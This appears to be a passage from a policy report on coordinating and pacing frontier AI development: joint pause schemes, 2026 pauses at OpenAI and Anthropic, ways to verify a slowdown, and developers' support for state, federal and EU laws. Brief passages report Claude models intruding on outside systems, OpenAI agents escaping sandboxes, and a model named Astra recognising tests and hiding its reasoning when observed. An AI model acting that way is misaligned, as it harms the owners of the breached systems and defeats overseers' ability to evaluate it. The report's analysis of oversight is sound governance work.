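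The people harmed are often not the company's customers. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. A company can answer for such harm only if somebody discovers it, and at least two victims of Claude's intrusions had not noticed them. A common minimum standard also need not reduce anyone's responsibility. Car makers must meet shared crash standards and can still be sued over a defective car. Zuckerberg himself accepted some common duties, including regular meetings on standards and best practice, when he signed the Accord a few days after the SAFA plan leaked.

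The summer's incidents offer evidence for both sides. Anthropic, Meta and Google were all working with the same testing partner, Irregular, which should worry anyone who wants the whole industry to rely on a few approved testers. But a common rule requiring someone to check the internet connection before each test would have taken very little effort to follow, and might have prevented the incidents at Anthropic and Meta.

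## Slowing or pausing development together

A developer that delays its next model could lose its lead, so developers tend to promise a slowdown only if their rivals slow down too. They could pause, which means stopping work on certain models, or pace themselves, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can catch up. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing by its result, as moderating the time at which AI systems above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. By this definition, a company that trains fewer models but reaches that level just as soon is not pacing itself.

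### From a failed test to a restart

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme in 2023 that would stop several developers whenever one of them discovers a sufficiently dangerous capability. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outsiders test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design a biological weapon.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, and stops developing and deploying similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already on the market and publishes no related research.
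3. The developer or a third party tells the other developers, who do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, works out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

If Lab A's model fails a hacking test, a joint pause agreement requires Lab B to stop training a similar model, even if Lab B's model has not failed any test, because similar models may well develop similar capabilities. Under an ordinary if-then commitment, a company has to stop only because of its own model's results. Members of the joint agreement also could not publish the weights of frontier models, since nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded.

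Alaga and Schuett don't specify how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause, or when two models count as similar. Lab B could probably continue if only models that share a design count as similar, but nearly every frontier developer would have to stop at once if using a similar amount of computing is enough.

The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who has power over the developers.

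| Version | Who runs the tests | Who watches for breaches | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers or an outsider | Whistleblowers and the public | Each developer |
| Contract between developers | An outside auditor | The other developers | The developers together |
| One shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Law | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

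Alaga and Schuett like the voluntary version least, because public pressure may be weaker than money or prestige. They find the shared auditor especially promising because every developer would face the same tests and thresholds, and the auditor could pass on a warning without the competitors having to talk to each other. In the long run they want a law, the only version that gives an elected government a say in the decision.

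In 2023 they thought that only METR, then called ARC Evals, could act as the shared auditor. METR is now closer to that role because it works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company has given it the power to stop a training run.

Much of the paper is about what could go wrong with the scheme. Nobody had tried it, so its benefits rested on "abstract plausibility considerations". Alaga and Schuett doubted that developers would sign a binding contract, and a developer that did sign could still pay the penalty and carry on. They suggested tying penalties to revenue, which in the worked example of the two labs would help keep the loss from a detected breach well above the gain.

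Companies could also abuse the tests. A developer might train its models to pass them without making the models any safer, which is a reason to keep some tests secret. The leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its rivals, or a developer that has fallen behind might trigger one to catch up. Either trick would probably need the help of several teams, so a good whistleblowing programme would make it riskier.

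A pause might also fail to slow AI progress. Researchers who cannot train large models could use the time to find better methods on small ones, and capabilities would then jump when the large runs resumed. Safety research can also increase capabilities. For instance, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it both better behaved and more useful. Alaga and Schuett would therefore limit the computing power and data available for research during a pause.

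They were less worried that a pause would let China catch up, because they expected pauses to be short, export controls to keep advanced chips scarce, and Chinese companies to have little incentive to build frontier models. The last reason has since become much less convincing. By November 2026 Amodei thought that American laboratories were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan report on his second essay.

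### Amodei's second and third steps

In September 2026 Amodei asked frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". This is the second step of his plan, after embedded evaluators. The law firm Holland & Knight describes two forms this step could take. Companies could set capability checkpoints. For example, once a model could exploit software flaws at a certain success rate, it would need specified alignment certificates before its developer could go further. Alternatively, companies could limit what goes into a model: the computing power, the kind of training runs, or the use of AI systems to improve AI systems.

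A checkpoint is a shared if-then commitment that does not slow a company until one of its models reaches the checkpoint. Limits on inputs slow everyone from the first day, so they are harder to agree on. Amodei concedes that companies may find ways around them.

Dario Amodei thinks regulation would be the most effective way to set the pace of AI development because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily" (quoted in The American Conservative, *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*). But laws take time, so he wants companies to set standards together in the meantime (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Some of this coordination would need government mediation or an antitrust waiver.

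The third step is to try to coordinate with China. The New Indian Express opinion column *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The level just below a full pause is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Amodei compares this limit to SALT, the Cold War talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles. The United States would keep its controls on exporting advanced chips to China throughout.

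In his November sequel, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". This is hard to reconcile with a plan whose highest level is a pause, although he may have meant a pause without China. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. His rivals would also benefit from an answer, because promising to stop if Anthropic does is pointless if Anthropic would not stop on any terms.

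Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support for the September plan, but the two governments it depends on did not. President Trump argued that the United States must not lose its lead and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. The United States and China agreed that month on a channel for reporting AI incidents, but this does not oblige either to slow down.

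The New Indian Express analyses the problem using a two-player race model from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model has four inputs: the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of the technology, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize to win. Depending on these inputs, both players pause, both race, both want to pause but fear the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the other races to catch up.

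The column places Amodei's plan in the last situation and criticises him for relying on chip controls to get out of it. In the model, the sprint ends when the player who is behind comes to fear a catastrophe more, and cutting its chip supply does not increase that fear. If the model is right, telling Beijing in detail what went wrong in July may do more for a joint slowdown than another round of export controls. Fewer chips would still slow the sprint, which would make a short American pause less risky.

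### A letter for companies and a pledge for staff

An informal draft letter proposes a simpler commitment, in which each company promises to stop if all the others sign and the US government approves. If each of a company's five rivals is 90 per cent likely to sign, independently of the others, and the government is 30 per cent likely to approve, the letter has only about an 18 per cent chance of taking effect. A company that never wanted to stop could therefore sign for the good publicity and count on the government to refuse.

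Supporters of the letter think it would be useful even if it never took effect, because companies would be saying publicly that everyone stopping would be safest and that stopping alone would be worse. But a promise to "stop" does not specify which work must end, for how long, or how a signatory would know that the others had complied. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, says Anthropic had already pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. The post calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept", since at least one rival would always refuse.

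*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a commitment that employees would make without their companies. Staff would promise to "walk away" from advancing AI models for at least K months once at least N employees at each frontier lab had signed. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and refuse all tasks except safety research. The suggested labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. The paper leaves N and K open and recommends first surveying staff to find out whether any version would appeal to them.

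A website would keep the names secret until every lab reached N, while publishing a running total for each lab under a label such as "Org. A". The secrecy would protect people who sign a pledge that never takes effect. The totals would show how many researchers are willing to take a personal risk, which the employees' open letter on pacing does not show.

Requiring N signatures at every lab gives the least willing workforce a veto. If N were 100, and 400 people signed at each of six labs but only 90 at the seventh, none of the 2,490 signatories would have to stop. Chinese researchers may face government scrutiny as well as the loss of their jobs. In the United States, foreign staff on H-1B visas have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they are dismissed.

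The website would also have to confirm where people work without alerting their employers, and the proposal offers no risk-free way to do this. Outsiders would have to trust the published totals. Once the names came out, colleagues could see who had really stopped, but if someone stayed at work and claimed to have switched to safety, outsiders would find that hard to check.

Even if signatories keep the pledge, it might slow progress less than they hope. One objection is that capabilities may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. AI systems also do a growing share of the research. By September 2026 Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from almost nothing at the start of the year.

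### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

None of these joint schemes took effect in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic instead each announced pauses in parts of their own work.

| Announced | What the company stopped | For how long | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to deploy, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Two weeks for the first; until 28 August for the large run | OpenAI's own statements |
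| Anthropic, 31 August | External hacking tests and higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks | Testing partners would know that the tests had stopped |
| OpenAI, by 25 September | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards | Newer models on the market by late November |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | An earlier statement in its share prospectus |

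The scope of these pauses matters as much as their length. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, and reinforcement learning comes later. OpenAI could pause reinforcement learning in August and keep pretraining its next model. In September it said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. It is unclear whether "with tool-use" applies to all three activities or only to inference (running a finished model). If it applies to all three, ordinary pretraining could have continued, because it does not involve tool use.

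Neither company made its restart depend on an outsider's judgement, as a shared auditor would have required. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* describes the release of OpenAI's Astra model, whose skill at hacking had led to the August pause. Safety testers found that about half the time, Astra recognised that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. They told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

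Outsiders know more about Anthropic's November delay, partly because the company was about to sell shares to the public. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to protect the model's weights. This is better evidence than an essay, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. The same post complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the run begin. However, METR's staff inside Anthropic may be able to see when the run starts, since a date reveals nothing about a model's design.

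A company that delays a training run for safety could make the delay much easier to check by giving an outside evaluator a dated training schedule in advance. Without a schedule, the evaluator can't tell whether the run was held back for safety or because the chips arrived late.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research into more capable successors. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes this as a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Security and safety research are exempt once the company has judged the model safe to use internally. Checking the rule would therefore mean reading records of who used the model and for what, and deciding whether a project that improved both safety and capability should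 have waited.

Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in capability research. If a developer finished a frontier model every three months, a 90-day wait would keep each model out of that research until its successor was ready. With a 14-day wait, the developer could use each model for about 11 weeks before the next one was ready.

Other developers did not visibly join in. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count.

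### Did the pauses cost anything?

80,000 Hours calls OpenAI's decision to delay its biggest training run "expensive", because a rival can use each week to win customers, investors and researchers. Amodei likewise called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no security or safety incident had triggered the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if not satisfied with its progress by January.

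Sceptics think OpenAI may have given up very little by pausing in August. If its agents kept breaking out of their sandboxes, more training in the same sandboxes might mainly have taught them to break out more often. Agents that hack other people's systems are also poor products, so OpenAI may have needed to fix the problem for purely commercial reasons. A pause for such reasons can still make people safer, but it is little evidence of whether the company would pause when doing so would hurt its business.

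Tech Trenches is also unimpressed by Anthropic's delay. Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, so the delay affected a future product while current ones kept earning money. (Anthropic has also postponed the general release of some newer models until it can better detect misuse.) Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement, but that proves little because index funds had to buy them that day whatever Amodei wrote.

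The effect of the six-week delay also depends on what the researchers do in the meantime. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every eight months, a training run that would have taken 100 days starting in November would take about 89 days starting six weeks later on the same processors. The model would then arrive 31 days late instead of 42. Anthropic has continued small-scale research during the delay, so it will probably recover some of the lost time this way.

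On the other hand, Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in recent months, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and is moving more than 100 others. These people can no longer work on making the next model more capable. The transfers could set the company back more than the six weeks, and they are better evidence that it is giving something up.

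Anthropic may have given up more in an earlier decision. In October Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, a company can give up part of its lead without a joint agreement. But doing this once gives its rivals little assurance that it would do so again.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

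Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, so the policy does not require it to stop in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

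Conversely, if a competitor takes stronger precautions with highly capable models than Anthropic does, the current policy requires Anthropic to match that company's level of risk reduction and to hold back deployment until it does.

Some observers thought OpenAI's August pause should have triggered this clause, while others thought the policy did not require Anthropic to pause. The second reading seems more natural. A posture is a company's precautions taken together, so Anthropic could respond to a rival's pause by saying that its own security or monitoring was already better. The clause also only delays deployment, so Anthropic could keep training. Nobody outside Anthropic is responsible for comparing the two companies' precautions.

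OpenAI's framework contains nearly the opposite provision. Since 2025 the company has reserved the right to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable requirements, as 80,000 Hours notes. Together the two clauses could lower standards at both companies. If a third developer released a dangerous model without safeguards, OpenAI could weaken its precautions, and Anthropic would then have a lower standard to match.

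### How outsiders could verify a slowdown

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The New Indian Express explains that other countries could detect atmospheric tests from a distance but not underground ones. SALT limited missiles, which satellites could count. Nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement this way, and from outside, a data centre training a new model looks like one answering users' questions.

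Electricity use and waste heat can show how much computing a data centre is doing. They could confirm that a company had kept a promise to leave a site idle or delay opening it. But they would not reveal a switch from serving customers to training a model on the same processors, because the site's total power draw might barely change.

Suppliers could provide some of the information needed to check a pause. Chip makers know how many processors they have sold to each customer, and cloud companies know how many a customer rents and for how long. Pretraining usually uses thousands of linked processors for weeks, a pattern that a cloud company can often recognise without reading the customer's data. Reinforcement learning is harder to spot because the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which looks similar to serving customers. Alaga and Schuett suggest that cloud companies could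 write pauses into their terms of service and restrict a customer's access to processors. That would have little effect on Google, which designs its own chips and runs its own data centres.

Inspectors inside a company could check whether its reported uses of computing add up to its total capacity. Suppose a developer has 100,000 processors, which gives it 72 million processor-hours in a 30-day month. If serving customers took 50 million hours and the declared research took 14 million, 8 million are unaccounted for. That is enough to run 10,000 processors all month on an undeclared model. The company could hide the run by overstating its customer use by 16 per cent, so inspectors would also need to compare the reported customer use with billing records. They would miss any computing that the company rented elsewhere under another name.

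Staff know things that meters cannot record, such as whether a run described as safety research was really meant to improve the next model. A whistleblower could also reveal that managers had kept a project off the inspectors' list. But a small secret project may have few witnesses, and employees who own valuable shares in the company have a strong reason to keep quiet.

Even if all these methods worked perfectly, they could still fail to detect progress from better algorithms. If the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months, a company that keeps its computing constant for a year can end the year with a model that would have needed 2.8 times as much computing at the start. The improvement may be a few hundred lines of code or an idea that one researcher explains to another in conversation.

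Measuring what the models can do would catch some of this. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that in November OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved over time, asked other developers to do the same, and proposed perplexity as a measure for pacing. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A score of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely next words. Companies could agree on how fast the score may fall, and that limit would cover gains from better algorithms as well as from extra processors.

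The scores would be comparable only if every company used the same text and divided it into words or parts of words in the same way. The scores would also not reflect most of what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, which is how developers train agents to carry out long tasks such as hacking. And a company could submit an older model while using a better one internally, so someone would still have to check its list of training runs.

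## Joint support for regulation

A law also binds developers that would stay out of a joint slowdown, so a company can support such a law without giving its rivals an advantage. OpenAI and Anthropic have backed several of the same state laws. The companies announced their support separately, but each bill sets the same terms for both.

"Supporting regulation" can mean very different things. A company accepts particular rules when it endorses a named bill, but not when it calls for regulation in general. It can go further by sending someone to testify for the bill. It can also propose amendments, which may strengthen the bill or leave it with little effect, or drop its opposition without endorsing anything. It can fund campaigns to elect or defeat legislators. In the European Union, it can sign a code of practice that explains how to comply with an existing law. An endorsement before a close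 vote can change the result, but one made after the legislature passes the bill can influence only the governor or president.

### California's first two attempts

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have made developers test their models for safety before release and held them accountable for potential harm, according to The Hill. In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. Among other things, it wanted to stop the state from punishing poor safety practices before they caused harm. Legislators accepted several of its proposals and dropped a planned new regulator. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. Elon Musk supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Newsom vetoed it that September.

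A comparison of the two versions shows that enforcement became weaker, but not whether the original would have passed without the changes. Anthropic's amendments could therefore have been an attempt to save the bill, or they could just have weakened it.

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It makes large developers disclose how they plan to mitigate catastrophic risks, sets up incident reporting and protects employees who raise concerns (Fortune, 2025). It does not require safety testing before release. KQED reported the signing under the headline *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

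Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it, although it preferred federal rules. OpenAI's position is less clear. While the bill was before the legislature, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking for "a different approach" in which companies would follow federal and global safety guidelines. *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose the bill. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who, after the signing, welcomed the law as a path to harmonised rules "if implemented correctly".

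A year later, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer listed SB 53 among the laws the company "has supported" (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* calls it a law OpenAI "originally opposed". On this record, "opposed" is slightly too strong, and "supported" is accurate only from the signing onwards.

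OpenAI has since asked California to expand the law's safeguards, as Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. One proposal would require a developer to notify any organisation whose security its models circumvented during development or testing, if the models materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. Two of the organisations whose systems Claude models entered had not noticed, so this duty would have mattered to them.

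### New York, Illinois and the laws on auditors

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before she signed it in December. The amended law drops that ban, largely follows SB 53, and caps the fines at $1 million and $3 million.

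New York does not require annual audits, though sources give different accounts of its audit rules. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that negotiators quietly removed an audit requirement after months of heavy industry influence. *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (WTTW News, 2026) reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer becomes large enough for the law to apply.

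Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, takes effect in January 2027 and requires audits from 2028. According to Latham & Watkins, only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill. A representative of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told a committee in May that it would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Three other industry groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress, also opposed it.

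Under SB 315, auditors check only whether a developer follows its own published framework, not whether a model is safe. That weakens TechNet's objection, and the vague wording of many frameworks is a bigger problem. The NYU centre therefore wants other states to set standards for the frameworks.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026 on who may check AI systems. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and sets rules on their independence, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 provides for approved organisations to assess AI systems. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says the state must certify these organisations by January 2028.

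SB 813 changed considerably during the summer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the June text, which would have created a seven-member commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards. The final version appears to have dropped the commission. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from McNerney's office, describes a voluntary framework under an existing state agency. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* still mentions the commission, so even reporters can lose track of which text a company has endorsed.

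According to Gizmodo, Anthropic had endorsed both bills by August, and OpenAI followed only hours before the signing. The Assembly had passed SB 813 by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August, according to LegiScan. OpenAI's endorsement came ten days later, so it could not have influenced that vote. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not previously endorsed some of the California bills it now supported, and said it had changed its mind because of the recent jump in capabilities.

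| Bill | Main requirement | Developers in favour | Who opposed it or wanted something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Test models before release; accountability for harm | Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments; Musk personally | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| SB 53, California (signed 2025) | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | Anthropic | OpenAI asked for a different approach |
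| RAISE Act, New York (signed 2025, amended 2026) | Much the same as SB 53, plus a state oversight office | OpenAI and Anthropic | Industry lobbying before the amendments |
| SB 315, Illinois (signed 2026) | Much the same as SB 53, plus annual outside audits | OpenAI and Anthropic | TechNet, NetChoice, CCIA, Chamber of Progress |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California (signed 2026) | Approve assessors and register auditors | OpenAI and Anthropic | Technology trade associations, on SB 813 |

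On 3 September, the five lead sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws asked all the frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, negotiated jointly and open to independent verification (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The sponsors had just passed binding rules, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. They did not see the framework as a replacement for state, federal or international action.

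### Calls for a federal law

OpenAI's statement of 9 September also asked Congress for mandatory national rules that depend on what a model can do, which Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) calls a major push for binding requirements. OpenAI wanted Congress to act before adjourning and expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but did not endorse a particular federal bill.

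Both companies want mandatory testing, which Anthropic had called for in June, but their proposals differ on the power to block a release, the part most likely to delay a product. Anthropic would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed, while the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

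Neither plan has become law. On 16 September Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to pass a bill requiring advanced models to have a "kill switch" controlled by their developers. He asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build such a switch into software for analysing prescriptions.

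Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) reported on 29 September, the day of the Accord, that senators might not even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. A Republican objection also blocked Democratic senator Mark Warner's safety bill, which he promised to keep pushing (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). When one senator can stop a bill without a vote, companies do not have to show whether they would accept its details.

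The most developed proposal in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. Developers of the largest models would have to publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). About a week before the bill was introduced, OpenAI said that many provisions in Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft deserved support.

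Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte. Her version would require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors. It would also reverse the bill's approach to state laws.

### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

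Congress can override state laws (preemption). Suppose it required an outside audit every two years. If that were a ceiling, Illinois could no longer require annual audits. If it were a floor, Illinois could keep them, but a state with weaker rules would have to accept the federal ones.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act was closer to a ceiling on state regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) quotes a clause against "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the state laws. On 19 November Trahan outlined a version that would keep more protective state laws in force. A company could have backed the July bill because it wanted federal safeguards, wanted to get rid of state ones, or both. Its response to Trahan's version should show which mattered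 more.

CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, wants one consistent standard and argues that conflicting rules burden smaller businesses most. His organisation estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on CCIA's assumption of faster AI adoption.

The objection that state rules conflict is so far weaker against the frontier safety laws than against state AI laws in general. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois closely follows California's and New York's definitions, thresholds and structure. OpenAI calls this convergence "reverse federalism", in which states copy one another until Congress can adopt the common version. But in July, Lehane warned in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) against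 "policy creep", or extra provisions that make the laws diverge. In September he added that harmonising the laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place".

Many state lawmakers fear that a federal law would do that. In June, 203 of them opposed a three-year freeze on some state AI laws in Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft. One was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, who said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His own bill, which did not pass, used the same size thresholds as California's law, yet the White House told Utah's Senate it was "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*).

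President Trump has also tried to limit state laws without Congress. His December 2025 order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over a broader Colorado AI law, but Colorado replaced it with a weaker one before any court ruled (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

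A floor could also lead to lawsuits. If a state required audits twice a year but set lower qualifications for the auditors, a court might have to decide whether the state's law was more protective than the floor.

### Signing the European code

The European Union already has a binding law, the AI Act, so companies there show support by agreeing to comply with it in a particular way. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models that pose what the law calls systemic risk, which it presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold.

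OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the rest as harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, and xAI must still meet its duties on transparency and copyright, but each has to show compliance in some other way.

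Companies that signed the safety chapter must give the Commission their safety frameworks and a report on each model the chapter covers, including material they leave out of the public versions. The Commission can compare these documents with the code's requirements. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts and test a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market.

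The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, 3 per cent is $600 million, compared with the Illinois maximum of $1 million for a first violation. In the worked example of the two labs, a larger loss made up for a lower chance of detection. The Commission's fines may need to do the same, since its enforcement team has 36 people, according to The Next Web.

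The Act applies to models that companies place on the European market, so it probably wouldn't cover a model that an American developer used only internally, however dangerous the model was. Companies have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply.

### Public support and private money

A company that supports a bill in public may be trying to weaken it in private. Comparing versions of the bill shows what changed, but rarely who asked for it. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic took part in negotiations over the Illinois law. Rebecca Kern, a reporter at The Capitol Forum, says the two companies helped shape both that law and New York's, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). If the companies or legislators published letters proposing specific wording, readers could see what each company wanted.

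Lobbying filings are weak evidence of whether a company supported a bill. Companies that lobby Congress must report every quarter which bills they lobbied on and how much they spent in total, and California has similar rules. Neither Congress nor California requires them to say which side they were on, so a supporter and an opponent could file identical reports. Testimony is better evidence because it is on the record and comes before the vote. Illinois also publishes slips on which people and organisations declare themselves for or against a bill.

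Trade associations make it harder to tell whether a company supports a bill. Google and Meta have long been members of CCIA and NetChoice, which fought the Illinois bill. A company can pay dues to such a group without taking a public position of its own, but membership does not prove that it agrees with the group on every bill.

Political spending provides the clearest documented case of a developer's stated support for regulation diverging from its leaders' actions. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally funds it, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also back it. The Next Web reports that it campaigns against state AI rules and has pledged $5 million in Florida's race for governor. In November 2025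 it announced that it would oppose the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act. OpenAI has praised that law and says it supported it.

The Next Web points out that the money is Brockman's rather than OpenAI's, and that the two positions are consistent if what matters is which rules states adopt. That is unlikely to reassure legislators, because anyone considering sponsoring a stricter bill has to weigh a possible endorsement from OpenAI against the risk of a well-funded campaign for their opponent. Anthropic's spending, by contrast, matched its public position. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

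### Do these laws keep newcomers out?

Aidan Gomez's worry about costs also applies to legislation. The Next Web notes that a well-resourced lab already does everything on OpenAI's federal list, but a smaller company would "have to build a department".

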